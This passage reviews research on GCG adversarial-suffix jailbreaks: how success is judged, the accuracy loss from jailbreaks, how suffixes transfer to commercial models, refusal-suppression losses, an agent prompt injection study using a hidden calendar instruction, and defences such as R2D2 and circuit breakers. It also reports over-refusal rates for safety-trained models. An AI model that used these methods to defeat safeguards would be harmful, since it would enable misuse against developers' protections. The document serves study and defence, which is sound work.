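To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from four models, one of which had no safety training left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the refusal-phrase judge scored replies 0.48 too high on average, and StrongREJECT 0.01 too high. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refusal-phrase judge also tended to rank jailbreak methods higher when people ranked them lower. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's. Most of the methods seem to have been handwritten prompts or translations, so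 this is only indirect evidence about GCG.

Two later studies compared judges on GCG itself. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the stricter judge and averaged ten runs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 AdvBench requests, with a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions as a judge.

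| Target of GCG | Refusal-phrase judge | Stricter judge | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93% | 63% | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 40% | Tan and colleagues |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 34% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 28% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 18% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The stricter judges rejected between a third and nearly two-thirds of the apparent successes. If an old success rate came from a refusal-phrase judge and a new one from a stricter judge, the new rate would therefore be much lower even if the models were equally easy to attack. How far this affects the original 2023 results is unclear. Zou and colleagues defined success as a reasonable attempt at the task and noted that assessing this may take human judgement, but Nguyen and colleagues trace the refusal-phrase rule to them.

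The gap between the two judges was wider for translation than for GCG. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the refusal-phrase judge counted 96% of the attempts as successes, while the stricter judge counted 2.7%. They read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The stricter judges make mistakes too. Nguyen and colleagues did not check theirs against human labels, and StrongREJECT may not be as accurate when a different model follows its instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested three standard judges, including a version of StrongREJECT, on their hand-labelled replies. StrongREJECT did best, but all three counted the gardening advice as a successful jailbreak. On Gemma 2, where the true success rate was 10%, the judges' estimates went as high as nearly 40%. These judges were developed on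 older models, which mostly either refused or complied, so recognising replies that only appear to comply was less important.

Tan and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where GCG succeeded on only 4% of AdvBench requests. They attribute the low rate to the model's size, but the three models they compared also differed in developer and training, so size is only one possible explanation. Each search ran for 200 steps with 100 candidates per step. That is 20,000 evaluations, about 8% of the 256,000 in the original GCG attack, so a full-length search would probably succeed more often.

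### Answers that are complete but wrong

A reply can also answer the question in full and get it wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this using questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse maths or biology questions, either through the system prompt or through further training, and then tried up to eight jailbreaks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded maths problems to sound harmful, for example by having the model add up bombs. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only the replies that gave an answer:

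jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 94% of grade-school maths problems right. PAIR's tax on these problems was as high as 91%, which would leave about 8% right. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26%. The tax was not smaller for larger models. When Nikolić and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, it was similarly high for most attacks.

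Some jailbreaks had little effect on accuracy, such as filling the prompt with many examples of compliance or putting a simple counter-instruction in the system prompt. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on the grade-school problems, but TAP's tax was among the highest and GCG's seems to have been much lower. This would make sense, because GCG leaves the wording of the question alone, while PAIR and TAP build a new prompt around it. The tax is probably a bigger problem for searches over readable prompts than for GCG.

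It is less clear whether effective jailbreaks generally make answers worse. Souly and colleagues compared 37 jailbreaks and found that the ones that most often got safety-trained models to reply also tended to lower the quality of answers from a model without safety training. The same jailbreaks tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 ordinary multiple-choice questions. Nikolić and colleagues tested fewer jailbreaks but scored answers more objectively, and found no clear link between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it worsened answers.

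### What a single prompt can ask for

Optimised prompts arguably suit some goals much better than others. GCG leaves the request in the prompt, so the model and any filter can read its aim. The search also has to detect success, which is easy when the goal is a single fact, such as which of four options is correct, or a visible behaviour, such as using a banned word.

Prompt optimisation is much harder when the goal is a long task in which each step depends on the last. Someone opening a restaurant needs a menu, then costs based on the menu, then supplier orders based on the costs. The later requests don't exist yet when the search runs, so the attacker can optimise a prompt for the first request and hope that it keeps working for the rest. If each of ten steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, the whole task would succeed about 11% of the time.

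This argument is mostly interpretation. It is a fact about GCG's design that the request stays in the prompt, and researchers have measured how often openings lead nowhere and how much accuracy some jailbreaks lose. None of these measurements compares single facts with long, dependent work, and some of the nearest evidence points the other way:

- Harder problems did not bring a higher jailbreak tax. PAIR and TAP lost the most accuracy on grade-school maths, not on competition maths.
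- Nikolić and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, which tests jailbroken models on tasks they carry out as agents. It found little loss of ability, although it used only one jailbreak.
- Tan and colleagues found that GCG worked better on requests for code than on AdvBench. Success rose from 4% to 12% on gpt-oss-20b and from 40% to 63% on Llama 3.2 1B.

The result on code is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful, not whether the code ran, and each request needed only one reply. Tan and colleagues suggest that models are worse at recognising harmful intent in requests for code. If so, the result supports one part of the argument, that a prompt is easier to refuse when its aim is obvious.

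### Scoring the whole reply

A search can also target the whole reply. PAIR and TAP score whole replies, though they don't use gradients. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to GCG. The program generates a few replies to the current prompt, and a judge model scores each one from 0 to 1. The search then favours changes to the prompt that make the higher-scoring replies more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. In the basic form, each reply's weight is its score minus the average score of the others.

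For example, suppose three replies to the pancake request are a full recipe (0.9), a vague description (0.2) and a refusal (0.1). Their weights are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45, so the search moves towards the recipe, whether or not it starts with "Sure", and away from the other two.

Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's main settings and tested both targets on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Target is the opening | Target is the whole reply |
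|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to break off harmful output. Their attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 2% for ordinary GCG, so testing with ordinary GCG alone would have made the defence look almost perfect. They report 50% for a stronger version of their attack, measured only on requests where GCG had already beaten the undefended model.

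The same judge guided the GCG search and scored the final replies, so the search may have raised its scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues also tried the new target with another gradient method, projected gradient descent, using one judge to guide the search and a different one to score the replies. Success rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. The improvement therefore seems real, though on some models it may be smaller than the GCG results suggest.

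The choice of target may matter more than the gradient. On Llama 3 8B, a search that proposed swaps at random and used the whole-reply score to choose among them did much better than ordinary GCG.

Scoring whole replies addresses the problem of empty answers, but it helps much less with long tasks whose steps depend on one another. The searches used no more than the first 128 tokens of a reply and the final tests used the first 512, and each attack was still designed to get one answer to one stated request. Geisler and colleagues also had the weights of every model they attacked, whereas someone attacking a commercial model would need the improved suffixes to transfer to it from other models.

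## Why do suffixes found on open models rarely work on commercial ones?

GCG needs a model's gradients, but a commercial service only accepts and returns text. An attacker therefore has to run the search on an open model and hope the suffix also works on the commercial one.

GCG's search gets feedback only from the open model, so nothing in its loss rewards transfer. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of overlapping sets. A suffix transfers only if it belongs to both the set of prompts that jailbreak the open model and the set that jailbreak the commercial one. Suppose 1,000 suffixes jailbreak an open model, and 50 of them also work on a commercial model. If the search found one of the 1,000 at random, the suffix would transfer 5% of the time. If the search tends to find suffixes that exploit quirks of the open model, the rate will be lower.

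A suffix may also fail because the closed model divides text into tokens differently. GCG chooses specific tokens, but the attacker sends text, and a word that is one token in the open model might be three in the closed one. Some suffixes transfer anyway, even between models with quite different vocabularies.

### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those models plus two from Guanaco, another family of open chat models. They joined the three to make a fourth, longer suffix, then sent 388 new requests to five commercial models. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked.

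| Target | Request alone | Better Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

(The paper is not consistent about the totals. Its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two OpenAI models, and a later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

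The highest success rates allow up to four tries per request. On GPT-4, the best single suffix worked 34.5% of the time. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any one complied. A request to PaLM-2 could therefore have had 32 chances to succeed, whereas the GPT and Claude models ran with randomness turned off.

Transfer was uneven from the start and depended heavily on the source model. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the attack success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes together helped on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which more often failed to process the long, garbled prompt and asked for clarification. Some suffixes therefore fail to transfer because the prompt is too garbled, not because the model refuses the request.

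Zou and colleagues sent their results to the developers before publishing and expected the exact suffixes they printed to stop working.

### Similar models and overfitting

Zou and colleagues suggested that the rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. This makes Vicuna in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image classifiers has long shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. If this explanation is right, the 2023 results overstated how well suffixes transfer in general.

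The table only partly supports this explanation. The better Vicuna suffix did no better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, and only slightly better than on PaLM-2, though PaLM-2 had the advantage of its eight replies. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes optimised on models trained on Claude's outputs transferred best on average across a set of black-box models, which would be surprising if copying ChatGPT were the main cause. They proposed testing this directly by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes from each copy work better on the model it was copied from.

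Long searches can also make transfer worse. In Zou and colleagues' run on four models, the success rate on black-box models rose during the first half, while the loss on the source models fell quickly, then declined during the second half as the loss levelled off. This looks like overfitting, where the search keeps tuning the suffix to details that only the source models share. An attacker can't see the decline without testing on the target. Zou and colleagues kept the suffix with the lowest loss over 500 steps, so stopping earlier might have raised some of their figures.

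### Transfer between open models

When a suffix fails on a commercial model, the cause is unclear, because the developer may have patched the model or put a filter in front of it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) avoided this problem in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* by studying 13 open models. They repeated the 2023 searches with three sets of source models, ran each search three times, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the request alone.

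Suffixes transferred inconsistently, and especially poorly to the six models whose developers had used preference training for safety. On three of these (Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B), the average gain was zero. Suffixes transferred to some models without such training, such as MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, but not to OpenChat 3.5. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

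Part of the problem was that the search method, GCG, often failed even on the models it was run on. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes optimised directly on the model raised the success rate by only four percentage points. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models failed on both. A suffix that doesn't work on its own source model is unlikely to work elsewhere, so these results don't separate poor transfer from poor optimisation. The judge was Llama Guard, which misses many real jailbreaks, so the true gains may be somewhat larger. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

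In a smaller study, *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used suffixes that mostly did work on the models they were optimised on. They ran GCG on five open models with 100 requests and tried each suffix on all five. They counted a success if the tokens worked when placed either after the request or before it.

| Source | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
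|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

The target seems to matter more than the source. Suffixes from every source model transferred to Vicuna at least half the time, but none transferred to Llama 2. Llama 2 was also the best source for three of the other four models, perhaps because a suffix that gets past its stronger training relies less on the weaknesses of one model. Trying each suffix in two positions made a large difference on Vicuna, where transfer was only 15–25% with the tokens in their usual place after the request.

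Early work on these attacks usually tested them on Vicuna, which is unusually easy to jailbreak. Commercial models are presumably harder, like Llama 2, because their developers put far more effort into safety training than Vicuna's did.

### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties of suffixes that transfer. They mainly used the refusal direction. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The refusal direction is the average of these lists over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones. Earlier researchers had found that subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes it refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

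Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the developer has again banned pancake recipes. Requests for pancake recipes average (5, 2) and other requests average (1, 2), so the refusal direction is (4, 0), and only the first number matters for refusal. One pancake request gives (5, 3). With a suffix added, it gives (2, 4). Ball and colleagues would describe this suffix in two ways:

- The suffix push is how far the activations move away from refusal. It is the activations' dot product with the refusal direction before the suffix, minus the same product after it: (5 × 4) − (2 × 4) = 12.
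- The orthogonal shift is how far they move in directions unrelated to refusal. Here the second number changes by 1.

The team made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tried them on the other requests. They then used a regression to find what predicted success. Suffix push was the strongest predictor on three of the models. On Vicuna 13B, how strongly the request alone lined up with the refusal direction was a stronger predictor than suffix push. With the other factors at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 on the other three. Similarity of meaning between two requests was only a weak predictor, so a suffix optimised on one request is not much more likely to work on a similar request than on an unrelated one.

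Most of this concerns transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair. Suffix push again predicted success when suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 3B, with the odds rising almost fourfold per standard deviation. Too few suffixes worked in the other direction for the regression to show any significant effect. They didn't test commercial models, whose activations an attacker couldn't measure.

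When Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss to favour a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1% of 40,000 tests. Favouring it too strongly lowered the rate to about 1%. At least in this form, the size of the push is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for improving it.

### Suffixes that do transfer

Other researchers had much more success using the refusal direction. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, first compared how well different suffixes worked. They used ordinary GCG to make 50 suffixes, each for one request, and tried every suffix on all 50 requests. On Llama 2, a suffix worked on its own request 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of the requests. Results on other models were just as uneven. On one version of Mistral 7B, the usual method of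 using each suffix only on its own request gave 22% transfer, while the best single suffix gave 82%.

Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of suffixes transfer widely, so an average rate doesn't show that a few suffixes are far more dangerous than the rest. An attacker needs only one of these, but has to try the candidates on the target to find it. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team picked the best suffix using the same requests on which it reported the result.

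They then added a term to GCG's loss that penalises activations along the refusal direction. An earlier version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), reported that suffixes made this way on Llama 3 worked on GPT-3.5 for 86% of requests, GPT-4 for 36% and GPT-4o for 22%. In the 2025 version, they tested a single suffix on 50 requests that the search had not used, and added the same term to AutoDAN, the genetic search that produces readable prompts.

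| Search on Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with refusal suppression | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with refusal suppression | 90% | 52% | 76% |

These results are the best evidence that optimised prompts can work on commercial models. The fall on GPT-4 from 36% to 30% means little, because it amounts to only three requests out of 50. Huang and colleagues also report success rates of 48% on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models. None of these attacks needed log-probabilities or a search against the target.

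The table also suggests that much of the difficulty is specific to gibberish suffixes. Even without refusal suppression, AutoDAN's readable prompts transferred to GPT-4o 56% of the time, compared with 2% for GCG's gibberish suffixes.

Yang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to GCG's target, which requires the model to begin its reply with exact wording. They argue that this steers the search towards suffixes that suit how that particular model phrases its replies, although the attacker only needs some form of compliance. With Llama 3 8B as the source, loosening this requirement raised transfer from 47% to 72% on GPT-3.5, but only from 6% to 14% on GPT-4. With the ordinary target, GPT-4 sometimes replied that the jumbled text made the request unclear, much as it had for Zou and colleagues.

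The two teams report different rates on GPT-4 (30–36% and 14%), which is unsurprising because they used different requests and judges. Every commercial model in these tests is older than GPT-5, which is a bigger limitation.

### Tests on newer commercial models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, ETH Zurich, 2026) measured how well attacks transfer to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks. In a typical case, a user asks an assistant who else is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email a stranger.

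The tests ran in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where a model can use tools such as email, a bank account and a booking system. Hofer and colleagues combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of four settings, for 80 pairs. An attack counted as a success only if the simulated email went out or the money moved. A program checked this directly, which avoids most of the problems with judges.

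GCG optimised 30 tokens, 15 before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, on the open model Qwen3 4B. TAP used GPT-5 to write the prompts and needed only the target's replies and tool calls. For both methods, the researchers made attacks for individual pairs as well as universal attacks, which they optimised on 18 separate training pairs. They ran every search four times and tested each result six times.

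| Attack | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, individual | 23.0% | Under 1% (transferred from open models) |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% (transferred from open models) |
| TAP, individual | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

TAP did almost twice as well as GCG on Qwen3 4B despite having less access to the model. GCG's gradient seems to have helped little here. When Hofer and colleagues replaced gradient-guided swaps with random ones in two of the settings, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% with the gradient. But TAP's lead depended on a strong attacker model. With GPT-5-mini writing the prompts, universal TAP's success rate fell to 10.7% on Qwen3 4B, less than half of GCG's, and to 0.4% on GPT-5.

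To study transfer more closely, researchers took 20 pairs where GCG had worked on Qwen3 4B and sent the same strings to seven other models.

| Target | Individual strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

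Size explains little of this pattern. Qwen3 235B is almost 60 times as large as the source model, yet the strings worked on it about a quarter of the time. They mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how similarly two developers train their models, as with Vicuna and ChatGPT. The result seems to conflict with Meade and colleagues, who found no reliable transfer even between Llama 2 7B and 13B. However, their suffixes often failed on the source model as well, while Hofer and colleagues kept only cases where the attack had worked on the source.

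Hofer and colleagues also report that universal TAP compromised 30% of the pairs on GPT-5 within four attempts. An attempt here probably includes all six tests of one search's result, giving each pair 24 chances, though the paper doesn't spell this out. If an attempt were a single run with a 4.7% success rate, four attempts could succeed on at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of pairs, even if no pair were broken twice.

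On that reading, the two figures for GPT-5 are compatible. If all pairs were equally vulnerable, 24 independent runs at 4.7% would break 69% of them. Only 30% were broken, so the successes were concentrated in 24 of the 80 pairs, where the attack worked about 16% of the time. It never worked on the other 56. Individual TAP attacks broke only about 14% of pairs, but worked on those roughly a third of the time. An attacker who can choose the task and try repeatedly faces a weaker defence than "about 5%" suggests.

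GCG strings failed almost completely on three of the four commercial models, which is the clearest recent evidence on transfer. It is limited evidence about jailbreaks, because a model could learn to ignore instructions in a calendar entry without getting better at refusing harmful requests. GPT-5 often avoided the attack by asking the user a clarifying question, which would do less to stop a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Hofer and colleagues also used only one source model and the ordinary GCG loss. They acknowledge that optimising on several models at once might transfer better, and they did not try refusal suppression, so it is unclear whether the 2024 and 2025 results would hold on GPT-5 or its successors.

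There is some contrary evidence for newer models too. Hofer and colleagues cite AutoInject, a 2026 method that trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, as achieving high success rates on several frontier models in the same environment. But they also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model, so poor transfer is not confined to GCG.

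### What the interface gives away

An attacker who can't rely on transfer would prefer to search on the commercial model itself, but how well that works depends on whether its interface returns log-probabilities. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the chance of "Sure" from 0.1% to 0.2%. Without log-probabilities, the attacker has to estimate both chances by counting replies. Detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) takes about 23,500 replies to each prompt. A search can work with noisier comparisons, but random search makes up to 10,000 comparisons in a run, so needing even a small fraction of that many replies for each one would make it impractical.

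Withholding log-probabilities also makes a model less useful to ordinary users. Suppose a bakery uses a model to label customer messages as complaints or not, and wants a person to read any message where the model gives its label a probability below 80%. Log-probabilities would provide the label and its probability in one call. Without them, the bakery could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, but the estimate would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. It could instead ask the model to state its confidence, but that figure may not match the actual probabilities. Researchers lose a convenient way to score multiple-choice tests and check whether a model's confidence is justified, and outside security testers lose the same feedback as attackers.

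Partial restrictions inconvenience users less, but some don't prevent attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search still worked with log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens and some noise in the values. OpenAI's change to its option for adjusting token probabilities was better targeted, because it stopped two attacks but still let users ban a word or steer the model towards "yes" or "no". A provider could also limit log-probabilities to accounts it has vetted, which would cause other users some inconvenience.

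These restrictions don't affect a suffix that already transfers, because the attacker needs no feedback from the target to use it. They don't stop PAIR or TAP either.

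## What does safety training change?

A suffix can fail on a commercial model because it transfers poorly, and also because the developer has trained the model to resist it. Most of what researchers know about the effect of this training comes from open models, where they can run GCG directly on the weights without a filter blocking the attack.

### Preference training on refusals

In preference training, the model sees two replies to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. If the developer has banned pancake recipes, the better reply is the refusal. One common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

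loss = −log σ(β × (change in log p(refusal) − change in log p(recipe)))

Each change is relative to the model before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training raises the refusal's log-probability by 2 and lowers the recipe's by 3, the loss falls to 0.47.

The loss covers only the prompts in the training data, so whether the model still refuses a request followed by 20 strange tokens depends on how well it generalises. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. The results below are for 200 plain requests. A version of Llama 2 13B trained to judge the answers counted a clear attempt at the task as a success, even if it contained mistakes.

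| Model | Request alone | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 93.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 90.0% | 65.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 1.0% |

Vicuna refuses most plain harmful requests and Zephyr refuses few, but GCG jailbreaks both equally often. Refusing plain requests is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist optimised prompts. Llama 2, which Meta gave preference training for safety, resists GCG much better, although the attack still succeeds about a third of the time.

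This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models also differ in their original training data. Model size, however, does not seem to matter. Llama 2 70B is ten times as large as the 7B version but no harder to break, and Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within any of six model families. These findings count against Tan and colleagues' suggestion that gpt-oss-20b resisted GCG because of its size.

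Refusing more harmful requests can mean refusing more harmless ones. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OR-Bench Hard, a set of 1,320 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3 8B, which had extensive safety training, refused 66.0% of them, compared with 22.1% for Mistral 7B. On XSTest, an older test of the same kind, Llama 3 refused only 3.6% and Mistral 8.0%. Safety training seems to increase refusals of harmless prompts mainly when they look very suspicious.

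### Training against the search itself

Adversarial training runs the attack during training. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GCG in R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). Generating a single GCG suffix took them 20 minutes on a large GPU, which is too slow to repeat for every update, so they kept a pool of 180 requests with suffixes and improved the suffixes a little at a time. Training ran for 500 rounds of two steps each.

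1. Draw eight requests from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each suffix, against the model as it currently stands.
2. Update the model's weights to make GCG's target opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary instructions so that the model stays useful.

Every 50 rounds, they restarted a fifth of the pool, which kept the suffixes varied. The loss is

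loss = −log(1 − p(opening)) − log p(refusal) + loss on ordinary instructions

Suppose a suffix gives "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" a probability of 0.9 and the refusal 0.05. The first two terms are 2.3 and 3.0. If training changes those probabilities to 0.01 and 0.95, the terms fall to 0.01 and 0.05. The whole run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Making 4,000 suffixes from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

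The R2D2 model was trained from the Mistral 7B base model using Zephyr's code, so Zephyr is the natural comparison. Over all 400 text requests in the benchmark, GCG's success rate was 69.5% on Zephyr and 5.5% on the R2D2 model. GCG could no longer reach a low loss, which means its search was stalling. The success rates of the other two attacks fell much less, from 58.8% to 48.0% for PAIR and from 66.5% to 60.8% for TAP.

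The R2D2 model seems to have learned partly to react to odd suffixes. HarmBench includes 100 requests that refer to a supplied passage of text. R2D2 complied with 48% of these when it received the request alone, but only 21% when GCG had added a suffix. Suffixes transferred from other models never worked. A tester who tried only GCG would therefore have thought the model was safer than it was.

R2D2 also made the model somewhat less capable, though estimates of the loss differ. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of 10, Mazeika and colleagues report 6.0 for R2D2 and 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) report 6.0 and 7.6 for the same two models in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Neither comparison shows how often R2D2 refuses harmless requests.

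A more recent method is designed to mislead the search. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, choose tokens as traps and train the model so that a suffix containing one gets a lower attack loss than a random suffix. A second term in the training objective keeps that loss too high for the suffix to produce a jailbreak. A search guided by the loss then tends to settle on a suffix that looks promising but doesn't work. If a suffix does work, it will probably contain trap tokens, which help the defender trace it.

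Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% on open models, and say the defence holds even when the attacker knows the trap suffixes. But the method is designed for attackers who score suffixes by the probability of a fixed harmful reply. It makes that score misleading, which does not necessarily make the model less willing to comply, and a search that scores whole replies might avoid the traps.

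### Refusing after starting to comply

Since ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, Qi and colleagues proposed training the model to recover. The training examples contain a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. In the pancake example, the reply might run "Sure, here is a pancake recipe. Take two cups of" and then break off with "I can't help with recipes." Training minimises

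loss = −log p(refusal | request + first *k* tokens of the harmful answer)

with *k* varying between examples. GCG's loss rewards only the opening, so a model trained this way can produce the opening and still refuse. Qi and colleagues found that this made supplied openings mostly ineffective and reduced GCG's success rate without eliminating it.

Other kinds of safety training can leave models vulnerable to prefilling, in which someone else writes the opening of the model's reply. When Zou, Phan and colleagues prefilled Llama 3 8B's replies, the share that were harmful rose from 12.4% to 84.9%, so even Meta's newer training was still shallow in this sense. Prefilling also worked on R2D2 46.9% of the time, compared with 7.8% for GCG in the same tests. R2D2 had learned to refuse at the start of a reply, and it resisted far less when the start was already written.

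### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers aim to change the activations that go with harmful content so that the model can't continue with it, whatever prompt brought it to that point. The method of Zou, Phan and colleagues compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the original:

loss = *a* × max(0, cosine similarity to the original, on harmful text) + *b* × distance from the original, on harmless text

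Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose harmful text gives the activations (3, 4) in the original model. If the new model gives (4, 3), the similarity is 0.96, so the first term is still large. If it gives (4, −3), the similarity is 0, and the first term doesn't push it any lower. Over the course of training, the weight *a* halves while *b* rises from zero to the same final value, so the model first learns to disrupt its activations on harmful text and then increasingly to preserve them on other text.

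Llama 3 normally refuses harmful requests, so it rarely produces the activations that need changing. Zou, Phan and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some training examples and kept only the harmful answers. They did not train on adversarial suffixes. They then tested the results with HarmBench.

| Attack or test | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
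|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 does slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and in a multilingual test (4.7% against 7.3%). Circuit breakers do far better against the other attacks in the table, including one that changes the embeddings directly and so isn't limited to real tokens. These were standard attacks. Attacks designed for a specific defence succeed more often, as Geisler and colleagues' whole-reply search showed.

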